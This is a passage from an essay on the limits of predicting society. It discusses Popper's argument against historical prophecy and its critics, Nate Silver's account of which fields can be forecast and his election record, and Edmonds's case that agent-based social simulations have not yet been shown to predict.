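The third step doesn't strictly follow from the first two. History can depend strongly on something unpredictable and still have features that don't depend on it. An amateur watching a chess grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win.

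Popper wrote that his argument refutes predictions of historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. He did not mean it to rule out the conditional predictions of economists. The practical question about any social forecast is therefore how much a new discovery could change the result. Everyone who will be 80 in 2050 is already alive, so demographers can put an upper limit on their number that no discovery will raise. How many of them survive until then depends partly on medicine, so a discovery could change that part of the forecast.

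*Large predictions in history* (2013) uses a biologist's projection of how a disease will spread through an isolated population of birds as an example of a well-supported prediction. An epidemiologist who makes the same projection for people has to add the condition that nobody finds a vaccine or a treatment, or guess when somebody will, because people, unlike birds, can invent them.

Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, argues that Popper did not show that human behaviour is wholly unpredictable, as some of his admirers believe, since the third step only mentions the course of history. Masrani's example of a legitimate prediction comes from the economist Javier Milei, before he became president of Argentina. Milei wrote that if the government lifted its currency controls without a very strong boost to confidence, inflation would climb to about 150 per cent, or to about 450 per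 cent in a worse case. This prediction has a condition and a number, as Popper wanted, but it is hard to test. Milei's government lifted most of the controls in April 2025, and inflation for that year was only about 30 per cent. This does not clearly refute the prediction, because Milei can say that confidence had risen enough, and it is hard to show otherwise.

A harder case is a forecast that mixes physics with human choices. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to Masrani that people plan around climate forecasts for 2100, and that forecasting advanced AI is more difficult but not different in kind. Masrani replied that climatologists rely on laws, while forecasters of technology have only trends, which can stop at any time. That is only partly true of climate forecasts. Physics determines how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the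 planet, but emissions depend partly on what people invent, so climatologists publish several projections, each for a different path of emissions. Masrani also called the prediction "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Popper's argument doesn't support this, because the forecast doesn't describe any discovery in advance. AI has also advanced so much since then that the forecast now looks quite reasonable.

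### Predictors outside the society

Popper's proof applies to a predictor that belongs to the system it predicts. Takács reports an argument by the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers (2010) that the puzzle of the two bulbs arises only if the predictor is inside the universe, the system learns of the prediction, and the system is set to do the opposite. A being outside the universe, who never had to reveal a prediction, could in principle make a perfect one.

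One society can sometimes predict another's discoveries, though there is no outsider to forecast human history as a whole. In June 1945 James Franck and other scientists on the American atomic bomb project warned their government that Soviet scientists could repeat their work within a few years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Franck's group could predict this discovery because they had already made it. Nobody could have predicted the American bomb in the same way, because nobody had made the discovery before.

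Takács objects to Rummens and Cuypers that once a predictor affects the system it predicts, the two become one system, and the problem of self-prediction returns. Popper had made the same point in 1950. The Americans and Soviets were not separate systems, since Soviet spies worked inside the American project and the US government published a long report in August 1945 on how it had made the bomb. But this contact made Franck's forecast more likely to come true. Such contact defeats a forecast only if the people concerned have a reason to act against it, like the contrary circuit.

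### What logic alone cannot supply

Popper said that his refutation was strictly logical, and critics have attacked this claim. An essay in Mises Wire argues that Popper simply defined future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet. This definition implies that nobody has such knowledge now, but not that there will be any. A teacher who tells a class "you can't know the answers to the questions you don't know the answers to" has not shown that the exam contains such questions. The essay accepts that people will probably keep learning unexpected things, but denies that Popper has proved it.

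This criticism seems right, and it leads to a more awkward one. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against some of its critics, but then argues that it depends on a weak form of historicism. This dependence may arise in the first step, because the argument applies to the next century only if knowledge continues to grow and shape history as it has so far. That is a large claim about the direction of history, drawn from a past trend, which is what Popper told historicists not to do. Similarly, the forum post *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* criticizes the physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, for warning against predicting technology from present ideas and then appearing to do it himself.

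Popper could instead rely on a weaker premise, that an unforeseen discovery *might* change the outcome. This is hard to deny and doesn't require predicting anything. But it shows only that the historicist can't be certain, which is also true of somebody forecasting next week's weather. To show that a particular forecast of history is worthless, a critic would have to argue that such discoveries are likely and important enough to make it wrong. I think a critic usually can when the forecast covers the whole economic system over a century. According to the Mises Wire essay, Popper's argument also leaves room for somebody to know that capitalism is doomed. Perhaps so, but they would have to know that nobody will discover a way to save it.

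Philosophers also disagree about how much it would matter if Popper were right. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, agrees with the logical positivists that predictive success is what qualifies a claim as an addition to scientific knowledge. By this standard, unpredictable innovation is a problem for social science in general. An economist's model of grain prices may predict well until somebody breeds a new kind of wheat, and then the economist must revise part of it. Popper was less troubled, because he wanted social scientists to find unintended consequences and to say what can't be done.

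McDonough raises a different limit, which is that the second step only concerns prediction by rational or scientific methods. McDonough therefore thinks that it defeats Marx, who claimed to have a science, but not Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who claimed to grasp the fate of civilisations by a kind of intuition. McDonough may be right about the logic. Even so, someone who claims to foresee history by intuition needs a record of successful forecasts before anyone else has a reason to believe them.

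### Sandberg on macrohistory

Sandberg (2021) argued in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, that Popper's critique goes too far. Sandberg holds that researchers can make claims that evidence could prove wrong about very large and long patterns in history (macrohistory) and about the distant future.

Theories of how societies change can be tested on the past. *Can we predict the future course of history?* cites Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of these changes and tests them on historical data. Turchin says he does this to find out which theories are right, not to make unconditional predictions of the future. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed in 1970 that early states arose where mountains, sea or desert stopped defeated farmers from moving away. Archaeologists could test his theory on a valley they have not yet dug. New inventions can't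 change what happened there four thousand years ago, so Popper's argument doesn't apply, though there are still few independent cases.

The distant future is harder to predict, but some claims about it depend very little on what people will discover. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If this grew by 3 per cent a year, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 300 years, and after 1,000 years it would be about a third of the sun's entire output. So energy use on Earth will not grow at that rate for 1,000 years. Only the discovery that some very well-tested physics is wrong could overturn this conclusion. This prediction about society covers a longer period than any Marx considered, and it would be easy to refute if it were wrong. But we can't tell from it when the growth will stop or whether people will choose to stop it, which is what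 most people would want to know.

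## Silver's view that some fields can be forecast and others cannot

Physicists can rule out a thousand years of steady growth in energy use, yet economists often can't tell whether next year will bring a recession. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver (2012) tried to explain such differences by comparing fields, and spoke to more than a hundred experts over four years. In 2003 he had designed PECOTA, a system that forecasts baseball players' statistics, and in 2008 his website FiveThirtyEight had correctly predicted the presidential winner in 49 of the 50 states and the winners of all 35 Senate races. He concluded that prediction was going badly in most fields and that he had been lucky in the ones he had chosen to forecast.

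Five factors recur in Silver's cases: the amount of data, how well people understand the mechanism, whether the rules stay the same, how soon forecasters learn that they were wrong, and what they gain by being right. He offers no formula for recognising a predictable field. All his figures are as of 2012.

| Field | Data | Mechanism | Rules | Feedback | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Plentiful | Known physics | Fixed | Daily | Mostly accuracy |
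| Baseball | 140 years of records | Fairly clear | Almost fixed | Daily in season | Winning games |
| US presidential elections | Many polls, few elections | Polls ask the voters | Fairly stable | Every four years | Pundits gain by being bold |
| Earthquakes | Few large ones | Hidden underground | Fixed | Decades or more | Mostly accuracy |
| The economy | Many statistics, few recessions | Disputed | Changing | Months, from poor data | Reputation |

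### Weather and baseball

Weather forecasters know roughly how the air behaves, down to its molecules. Their programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate what happens in each cell at each time step. Doubling the resolution requires twice as many cells in each of three directions and twice as many time steps, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times the computing power. Computers were improving fast enough to allow this about every eight years. By 2012, forecasters could predict where a hurricane would make landfall three times more accurately than 25 years earlier.

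Tiny errors of measurement still limit weather forecasts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that rounding a pressure reading from, say, 29.5168 to 29.517 could change a forecast for Kansas from clear skies to a thunderstorm. Forecasters now run a program many times from slightly different starting values. If a storm develops in 40 per cent of the runs, they take 40 per cent as a first estimate of the chance of rain and adjust it by judgement. According to the US National Weather Service, human forecasters made the computer's rain forecasts about 25 per cent more accurate. After a little more than a week, errors in the starting values grow large enough to make the forecast useless.

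The same forecasters issue tens of thousands of forecasts a year and see the results the next day, which gives them more practice at calibration than most other professions get.

Baseball is easier still to forecast, because pitchers and hitters take turns in a fixed order, so an analyst can usually tell who caused what, and hundreds of players add to the record every year. Luck has a large effect in the short run, since even the best teams lose about a third of their games, but it averages out over thousands of players. The analyst Bill James used such records to show that a typical player peaks at 27. Silver's forecasting system, PECOTA, added a range of possible outcomes for each player and beat its competitors at first. By about 2009 they had copied its methods and were sometimes beating it, though players had not become any harder to predict.

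### Elections

Political forecasters have a worse record. Before the 2000 presidential election, models published by political scientists predicted that Al Gore would win by 11 points, but he lost to George W. Bush. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that events political experts said had no chance of happening occurred about 15 per cent of the time.

Silver had more success with a less ambitious method. Pollsters ask voters how they plan to vote, and decades of polls can be compared with results. As he told WNYC Studios, that history shows how accurate polls have been at each point in a campaign, and a forecaster can turn this into odds. The method works without a theory of why people vote as they do, but it requires pollsters' future errors to be about as large as their past ones.

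### Earthquakes and the economy

Seismologists know a good deal about how often earthquakes happen but almost nothing about when the next one will come. For each extra point of magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times rarer. Around Tehran there were about fifteen earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 5.9 from 1960 to 2009, or about one every three years, which implies one of magnitude 6.0 to 6.9 about every thirty years. The US Geological Survey calls such an estimate a forecast. It reserves "prediction" for a claim about a definite time and place, which it says nobody can make. The stress that causes most earthquakes builds up around fifteen kilometres down, where nobody can measure it. In 1971 some scientists expected to be able to predict earthquakes within a decade, but forty years later Silver saw no progress towards that.

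A rate can still be useful. If San Francisco has a major earthquake every 35 years on average, the chance in any one year is about 1 in 35, regardless of when the last one happened. The chance of at least one in 30 years is then 1 − (34/35)³⁰, or about 58 per cent. An engineer can use that number to design a bridge, but residents can't use it to decide when to evacuate.

Economists can observe the economy, but it keeps changing. Silver relies on Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, who had correctly forecast the financial crisis and its causes. Hatzius told him that economic statistics rarely separate cause from effect, that what explained one business cycle may not explain the next, and that the data are poor. Silver found that economists could not predict recessions more than a few months ahead.

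They also claimed more certainty than they had. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks American economists how likely they think various rates of growth are, and their answers yield a range that should contain the true figure nine times in ten. By Silver's count, growth had fallen outside the range in six of 18 years, and a study going back to 1968 had found that it did so almost half the time. If each range had really had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, and the years had been independent, the probability of six or more misses in 18 years would have been about 0.6 per cent. Silver thinks the fault is general, and says in an interview on Farnam Street that ranges people intend to cover 90 per cent of outcomes usually cover about 50 per cent.

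Rating agencies made the worst error of this kind before the 2008 crisis, when they judged how safe bundles of mortgages were. Suppose an investor loses money only if all five mortgages in a bundle default, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. If the mortgages always default together, for example because house prices fall everywhere, the chance is 1 in 20. The agencies assumed that defaults were close to independent. Silver compares them to a driver who treats 20,000 safe trips made while sober as evidence about how safe it is to drive home drunk.

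### Taking noise for signal

Silver uses "signal" for the part of the data that reflects how the world works, and "noise" for the part that is there by accident. Overfitting means building a model that reproduces the noise as well as the signal. Silver imagines a thief who has to find a way of opening combination locks, but who practises on three and comes back with only their combinations, which are no help in opening any other lock.

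A forecaster who searches widely can mistake chance for a pattern without noticing. Suppose an economist has ten years of data and wants an indicator of whether growth will rise or fall each year. A series with no connection to the economy has a one-in-two chance of matching any given year, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. If the economist searches 10,000 such series, about ten will have a perfect record, and about five of those will be wrong in the eleventh year. One well-known indicator used the winner of the Super Bowl, American football's championship game, to forecast the stock market. On paper, there was only a 1 in 4.7 million chance that its record was luck, but the indicator later failed.

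Forecasters can make the same mistake with rare events. If a region has a magnitude 8 earthquake once every 500 years on average, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 50 years of records will contain none. A seismologist who fits a model too closely to those records will conclude that a magnitude 8 earthquake is impossible there. Engineers designed the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan for a magnitude of 8.6, partly because some seismologists thought nothing larger could happen. The earthquake that hit the plant in March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.1.

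More data does not solve overfitting, because it contains more accidental patterns. Forecasters also need a reason to expect a pattern to continue, beyond its fit with past data. Physics gives meteorologists such a reason, but economists disagree about their theories.

### Silver's remedy

Silver wants forecasters to give probabilities, draw on many sources, and revise often. He cites evidence that group forecasts are often 15 to 20 per cent more accurate than individual ones. He borrows Tetlock's division of experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who use many small ones. Foxes forecast better and improved with experience, while hedgehogs got worse as they gained credentials.

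For revising, Silver recommends Bayes's theorem, a rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that an economist thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of a recession next year. Then a warning sign appears, which in the past came before 60 per cent of recessions and in 10 per cent of other years. The new probability is

(0.15 × 0.60) ÷ (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10) = 0.09 ÷ 0.175, or about 51 per cent.

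If the sign had not appeared, the same rule would have given a probability of about 7 per cent. In either case the economist should change the estimate a lot but should not become certain. Somebody who starts at 0 or 100 per cent will never change their estimate, whatever happens.

Bayes's theorem gives the right probability only if the numbers put into it are right. If the economy has changed and the sign now appears in 30 per cent of ordinary years, the right answer is 26 per cent, but the economist will learn this only after several false alarms. Silver's remedy makes forecasters more honest about what they know, but it can't give economists the stable rules that meteorologists have.

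### What Silver takes from Popper

In the introduction to *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver writes that for Popper a hypothesis was scientific only if people could test it "in the real world by means of a prediction". Silver does not go so far as to call untestable theories unscientific or worthless. Popper himself thought that untestable ideas could be important, and that some had later grown into science. Silver worries that the few social theories we can test have done badly, so the many we can't test are probably wrong too.

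Silver's cases illustrate Popper's three conditions for long-range prediction well, though the passage is not about them. Baseball comes close to meeting all three. The economy is not stationary, and it is barely recurrent, with only eleven American recessions between the Second World War and 2012. Earthquakes probably follow the same rules as they did a million years ago, but large ones recur so slowly that our records are too short. The weather is stationary and recurrent enough over a few weeks, but forecasts still fail because it is so sensitive to small errors. A poll on the last weekend of a campaign needs society to stay the same for only about three days, which helps explain how election forecasts can succeed even though Popper thought nobody could prophesy society's future.

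Silver also considers the forecaster as well as the system. Popper's conditions would be the same for an honest economist and a dishonest one.

### The objection that modellers may not want accuracy

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund during the credit crisis, thought that Silver had not taken this nearly far enough. In *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption* (2012), on the blog mathbabe, she accuses him of assuming that a modeller's only goal is accuracy. This holds in poker, baseball and polling, where he made his name. In finance, she argues, bad models served the industry. Bankers needed top ratings to sell bad loans, the agencies supplied them, and people in the industry kept their bonuses. She concludes that the corrupt system produced the bad models and that better mathematics will not repair it. She proposes trusting modellers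 who lose money when their models are wrong and scrutinising all others.

Readers replied under O'Neil's post that Silver does discuss incentives. He shows that the Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain because unexpected rain angers viewers, and that economists forecast better anonymously than under their own names. He also calls it forecasting's "original sin" to put politics, personal glory or money before the truth. One reader cited an interview in which a former insider described bankers who did not understand their own products and raters who took their word for it. Downes, an education researcher, answered that building models is simply how science works. This misses O'Neil's point, because she builds models herself and objects to the motives behind some of them.

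The replies show that Silver does not ignore incentives. They are a much weaker defence of his account of the crisis as "a catastrophic failure of prediction", or of his suspicion that regulation is an excuse to avoid looking within ourselves. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, and modellers should correct them when evidence comes in. The rating agencies' mistakes made loans look too safe, which is what their customers were paying for. O'Neil seems to be right that bad incentives need a different remedy than overconfidence does. The insider's account suggests that both were involved.

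### Silver's own forecasts

After FiveThirtyEight called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 presidential election, people began to treat Silver as a kind of oracle. Silver (2015), in *Mostly I was getting credit for having pointed out the obvious*, attributed most of the remaining credit to luck. His model had given Barack Obama a 50.3 per cent chance of winning Florida, and had put the chance of getting every state right at only about 20 per cent. He called American presidential elections "the exception to the rule", a complex system whose outcomes are usually more certain than conventional wisdom implies.

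Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Silver had given him a 28.6 per cent chance, well above the consensus, according to Interview Magazine. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Final Projections 2016* (2016) gave Hillary Clinton 93 per cent. The two forecasters had much the same polls and differed mainly over how wrong the polls might be. The Consortium estimated Clinton's effective lead at 2.2 points and assumed a typical polling error of 1.1 points. On an ordinary bell curve, that gives her about 98 per cent, but the Consortium used a curve that allowed for more large errors. If the typical error is 4 points, the same lead gives about 71 per cent on an ordinary bell curve, which is almost exactly Silver's figure for Clinton. An election-day column in Quanta Magazine (2016) found no evidence for as much uncertainty as Silver's model had, and advised readers to discard both forecasts as outliers.

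Silver left FiveThirtyEight in 2023 and now publishes his model in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. *Nate Silver's final forecast* (Liu, 2024) reported that Kamala Harris won 50.015 per cent of the model's 80,000 simulations in 2024. Trump won the election and all seven swing states, and Silver pointed out that this map was the most common one in his simulations. If the swing states had been seven separate coin tosses, a Trump sweep would have had a 1 in 128 chance. Silver's model gave it a much higher chance because it assumed that polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. This was a real success, but the forecast was no more useful than a coin toss for predicting who would be president.

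*2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*, published by 538, the site Silver founded, found that the average late poll in competitive states missed the margin by 2.94 points, the smallest state-level error in at least 25 years. Even an error that small was too large for the polls to separate two candidates so close together.

Brier scores (lower is better) put all five presidential forecasts on one scale.

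| Election | Chance Silver's model gave the winner | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, Obama | 99% | 0.00 |
| 2012, Obama | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2016, Trump | 28.6% | 0.51 |
| 2020, Biden | 89% | 0.01 |
| 2024, Trump | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.16 |

Always forecasting 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, which is worse than the model's score. But if Obama had lost in 2012, the model's average would have been 0.32, worse than always forecasting 50 per cent. Twenty years of presidential elections are not enough to show whether a model can predict the winner. Silver has made far more state forecasts, but polling errors are often shared across states, so fifty state forecasts provide much less evidence than fifty independent tests.

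The midterm elections of November 2026 fitted his 2015 remark better. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that Silver gave the Democrats a 96 per cent chance of winning the House of Representatives and an 82 per cent chance of winning the Senate, and they won both. Morris, who runs a competing model, ranked Silver's first overall on six measures of accuracy. Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, put the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate at 75.5 per cent. Its chief executive boasted that the favourites on prediction markets had won 479 of the first 487 races, but this means little because most seats are safe for one party. Boniello (2026) reports in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* that Silver answered that the better models had been more confident than the markets, and sooner.

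In a passage in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), Silver recalls that the Senate was close to a toss-up when he launched the model in August, so most of his confidence came from polls in the last three months. Morris wrote on election morning that if the polls missed as they had in recent presidential years, the Democrats would probably end up with 50 Senate seats, just short of a majority.

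## Edmonds's case that models of society have not been shown to predict

Edmonds and his colleagues use Silver as their example of how to predict a social system properly. They note that he repeatedly tests his models on results nobody knows yet, keeps the models fairly simple, and uses a lot of data. He builds in only what he is fairly sure of, such as the rules of the Electoral College, and says what his models leave out. When a forecast goes wrong, he looks for the reason but keeps that analysis separate from the model.

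Edmonds complains that people who simulate societies rarely work like this, yet often write as if their simulations could predict. He blames a conflict between modellers' desire to claim predictive ability and the extreme difficulty of predicting social and ecological systems. Popper argued from the nature of history that nobody could prophesy it, whereas Edmonds argues more from the modellers' record so far. He accepts that somebody may one day build a simulation that predicts society, but he wants to see the evidence first.

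### Why simulations of societies go wrong

Social scientists have no theory of behaviour as well tested as the physics behind weather forecasts, so a modeller has to guess which processes to include. Edmonds and his colleagues say that including processes the modeller never considered would often completely change the results. Someone modelling the fishing port who had never heard of repair cooperatives would have left them out, and counting the boats more carefully would not have corrected the omission.

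The processes that a modeller does include rest on assumptions about people, and tiny errors in these assumptions can greatly change the result. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978. A hundred people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0, 1, 2 up to 99, so the first person starts, the second joins, and in the end all hundred riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person riots alone. The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small to detect with a survey.

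Modellers could find some of these errors by forecasting many cases and correcting the model each time. But social data rarely cover enough independent cases, and modellers often have to use a stand-in for the thing they want to measure. Even a long data series may contain little information. Edmonds and his colleagues cite Ormerod and Mounfield, who found in 2000 that macroeconomic series are mostly noise and thought this a key reason for economists' poor forecasting record.

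These problems overlap with Popper's conditions. A process missing from the model has the same effect as a disturbance from outside, and a shortage of cases means the system has not recurred often enough for anyone to learn its rules. Ecological systems that people exploit have the same difficulties. In a fishery, for example, fishing changes the fish stock, and the boats' owners respond to the change.

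A society can also change unpredictably without any outside cause. Moss (2008), in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, describes simulations in which agents mostly follow routines, change them only when something strong enough happens, and influence some other agents without all copying one another. Quiet periods alternate with unpredictable bursts of change. Models of household water use in southern England and of the conflict in Afghanistan both behaved this way, and Moss says that detailed data collected later confirmed the pattern.

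Moss adds that the changes in such systems may have no fixed variance, the usual measure of how widely values spread. If changes at least ten times as large are about 30 times rarer, a variance estimated from a record a thousand times as long will typically be about ten times as big, because the longer record contains much larger changes. The estimate never settles and keeps understating the risk. Moss thinks ordinary statistical forecasts might work between bursts, though nobody had proved it. A forecaster in a quiet period would still not know when it would end.

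### The rhetoric of prediction and the one exception

Edmonds uses "rhetoric of prediction" to mean talk that suggests modellers can predict more than they can. Modellers have understandable reasons for talking this way. Edmonds, Polhill and Hales (2019), in *Predicting Social Systems*, point out that every request to assess a policy before trying it is implicitly a demand for prediction. Scientists also treat prediction as the strongest test of a theory, so a modeller who can't claim it may worry about looking unscientific.

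As an example from economics, Edmonds and his colleagues cite a 1983 study by Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff and report that 37 of 40 econometric models failed on data newer than the models. Meese and Rogoff's best-known result is that none of the exchange-rate models they tried beat a forecast of no change over periods of up to a year, even when they gave the models the true later values of variables such as interest rates.

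Edmonds suspects that economists adjusted the failed models to fit their supposedly unseen test data, or published only the ones that fitted. Either practice would explain the failures, but so would a change in the economy after they built the models. Stricter testing would prevent only the failures caused by those practices.

Edmonds accepts one technical use of prediction, in which modellers predict the behaviour of their own simulation in order to understand it. He calls this meta-modelling. Even the person who wrote a large simulation can be puzzled by it. Suppose a modeller runs Schelling's program with households that want 30, then 40, then 50 per cent of their neighbours to be of their own kind, and sees segregation rise each time. The modeller predicts that 80 per cent will produce still more segregation, and runs the program to check. The prediction is badly wrong. Households that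 demanding hardly ever find a place that satisfies them, so they keep moving and the districts stay mixed.

The modeller has learned something about the program, but not necessarily about any city. This kind of prediction is possible because a computer program meets Popper's conditions almost perfectly, and the modeller can run it ten thousand times.

Edmonds and his colleagues ask much more of anyone who claims to predict society itself. Besides a record of success on several unseen cases, they want the modeller to state exactly what the model predicts, how accurately, and when people can rely on it. Readers should be able to see where adjusting the model stopped and predicting began, and they should have the code so they can look for conditions in which it fails. Edmonds also asks for independent checks and honesty about the model's past record.

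Most of these requirements are easy to meet, but testing a model on several cases can take a very long time. Ten presidential elections take forty years, and American politics will probably have changed by the end of them. A modeller therefore needs a system that stays the same throughout the test, and even a good model of slow or rare events may never pass.

### Whether a good explanation has to predict

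Some modellers think that simulations don't need to predict at all. In "Why Model?" (2008), Epstein listed sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, including explanation, guiding data collection, raising new questions, training practitioners and educating the public. He argued that anybody who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, and that writing it down at least lets other people see its assumptions.

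However, several of the sixteen need prediction in Edmonds's sense, including keeping expected outcomes within plausible ranges and offering options during a crisis. A health minister who prepares for 2,000 to 5,000 hospital patients is relying on the true number to fall in that range.

The philosophical dispute was over Epstein's claim that explanation does not imply prediction. He argued that plate tectonics explains earthquakes and the theory of static electricity explains lightning, but neither predicts when and where the next strike will happen. Evolution likewise explains new species, although nobody can predict next year's flu strain. Thompson and Derr replied in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* that plate tectonics does predict roughly where and when earthquakes happen. It can't predict that an earthquake of a certain power will strike a certain place on a certain day,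 but they argued that it can't explain that either. In their view, an explanation is strong to the extent that it can predict.

Thompson and Derr also drew a prediction from Schelling's model. If very demanding households never settle, mixed districts should contain many intolerant people trying to leave, and segregated districts should contain many tolerant people who are embarrassed to live there, but not enough to move. Thompson and Derr, who are not sociologists, suspected that research would confirm this. It might not, because tolerant people may choose mixed districts from the start. Still, sociologists could use the model to find something to check that they might not have thought of.

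The German modeller Klaus Troitzsch answered both sides in 2009 by separating three questions that people call prediction:

1. What kinds of behaviour can a system of this type show?
2. What kind of behaviour will this particular system show in the near future?
3. What state will this particular system be in?

Plate tectonics answers the first question well for earthquakes and partly answers the second for a particular fault, but it can't answer the third. Epstein denied that an explanation must answer the third question. Thompson and Derr mostly insisted that it must answer the first, so a modeller can agree with both.

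Rossiter (2010), in *Stuart Rossiter's contributions, 19 Nov 2010*, thought the argument over the word missed the simpler point that Epstein was asking why anybody builds models, whereas Thompson and Derr had assumed that the only reason could be scientific advance. That seems a fair defence of Epstein's list, but not of the sentence about explanation. Watts, Beck and colleagues, in *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality*, come closer to Thompson and Derr, arguing that social scientists should be interested in prediction even if they never intend to forecast anything.

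Edmonds agrees with Epstein that a simulation can explain without forecasting, but he values prediction partly because modellers find it hardest to fool themselves when they predict. He also argues that a modeller who changes a model's purpose must justify the model again. For example, a simulation built to explain last year's rise in rents would need a new justification before anyone used it to choose a rent policy.

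### The contest that nobody held

In 2018 the European Social Simulation Association invited modellers to forecast the Swedish general election of 9 September. ESSA (2018) argued that modellers who ask people to make costly decisions based on their models should be willing to bet on those models. Entrants had to use an agent-based model and public data, release their code, and give probabilities for which party or coalition would form the government and whether it would have a majority.

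At the association's August conference in Stockholm, each of the other participants could divide 20 tokens among the models they trusted. The model with the most tokens would win one title. After the election, the model that had given the actual outcome the highest probability would win another. Comparing the two winners would have shown whether modellers can recognise a good forecast in advance.

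The rules for the second title, unlike the Brier score, had no extra penalty for a confident mistake, so an entrant who thought a coalition had a 60 per cent chance could often improve their odds of winning by claiming 100 per cent.

The organisers needed at least two entrants by the end of April. Gary Polhill, who ran the contest, had to cancel it, and that August he argued for trying again in *Why the social simulation community should tackle prediction* (2018).

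The election gave the two traditional blocs 144 and 143 of the 349 seats, and the parties took more than four months to form a government. The new government was a minority coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, like the one before. A forecast of "no change" would have been right, and so hard for any simulation to beat.

Other people were willing to forecast Swedish elections. A notice from the Institute for Futures Studies (2022) describes Botten Ada, a statistical model that had forecast the 2014 election and was about to be used again for the 2022 one. The cancelled contest is therefore some evidence of how much agent-based modellers trusted their methods, but very little evidence of whether anyone can predict Swedish elections.

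### The 2019 challenge

In November 2019, after a conference discussion of a talk by Polhill, Edmonds and colleagues asked for documented examples of models that had predicted useful aspects of complex social systems. People could send in any published work, not only their own. In a later forum post, also titled *Predicting Social Systems*, Edmonds reported that one person had offered a possible example, but it turned out to explain known data. He had also begun to search the literature and had found no convincing case of a prediction made before the event.

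By then many teams were modelling Covid-19. Edmonds objected that many of them denied they were forecasting, and that none had a good record so far, since they kept adapting their models to the latest data. The first complaint seems stronger than the second. Weather forecasters also update their models with every new reading, but each forecast can still be checked against the weather on its date. Dated Covid forecasts could be scored in the same way.

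At least one candidate already existed when Edmonds, Polhill and Hales asked for examples. A year earlier, *Taiwan Local Elections in Taipei, New Taipei, and Taoyuan* (2018), from the Center for Complex Decision Analysis at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave predicted vote shares for the three cities two days before the vote. The center simulates individual voters and uses no opinion polls. Its researchers build many versions of a simulation from public data on past elections, keep the versions that come very close to the actual results, and run those forward to the next election.

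Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting elections with agent-based modeling*, describe two later live tests by the same team, one on Taiwan's January 2020 presidential election and one in six American states that November. According to Pekingnology's *Taiwan & US elections forecasting WITHOUT opinion polls*, the error in Taiwan was under 1 per cent.

Comparison with a baseline that repeats the 2016 vote shares makes this result look less impressive for the winner, Tsai Ing-wen, but more impressive for the main opposition party. Tsai took 57.1 per cent of the vote, up from 56.1 per cent in 2016, so the baseline would have missed her share by one point. It would have missed the opposition party's share by more than seven points.

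Tang Shiping's team tried again in 2024, when Silver's model rated the American presidential race as about even. Pekingnology's *Tang Shiping predicts Trump "highly likely" to win* (2024) reported the team's forecast, published before the election, that Trump had a better than 60 per cent chance of winning. He won, but one correct forecast at those odds is weak evidence that the team can predict elections.

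These forecasts meet Edmonds's most important demand, since the team published them before it could know the results, and did so several times. But the team itself judged the record to be accurate. The record also does not show that the method's accuracy depends on the simulated voters. A plain statistical model that adjusted past results for changes in the population and the economy might do just as well, and only a direct comparison could show whether it does.

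### How much the missing successes prove

Modellers had remarked on the lack of successful predictions long before 2019. One quoted in *What is the point... of social simulation modelling?* (2009) wrote that, as far as anybody knew, nobody had ever correctly forecast a market crash or recovery in real time. This is too strong if it covers people as well as simulations, because Silver credits Hatzius with forecasting the financial crisis.

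The fewer attempts modellers have made to predict, the less their lack of success proves. If they succeeded half the time, three attempts would all fail one time in eight, but forty would all fail only about one time in a trillion. Agent-based modellers seem much closer to the first case, since Edmonds and his colleagues themselves say that modellers rarely attempt prediction as they define it. Hofman and colleagues say that social scientists in general have looked for causal explanations and often ignored how accurately these predict. The Institute for Futures Studies suggests that social scientists may make so few predictions partly because society is complex and partly because they have no common way of testing predictions.

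The lack of reported successes is some evidence against predictive models of society. Journals prefer successes to failures, and anybody who could reliably forecast a society with a simulation would have good reason to announce it, so a clear success would probably be well known by now. The people who knew these models best were also unwilling to test them publicly in the Swedish contest, which counts somewhat against the models too. But they had other reasons not to enter, since it took a lot of work for no prize except kudos, and a bad forecast would have been embarrassing. Companies with a good model of prices or demand also have a strong reason to keep it secret.

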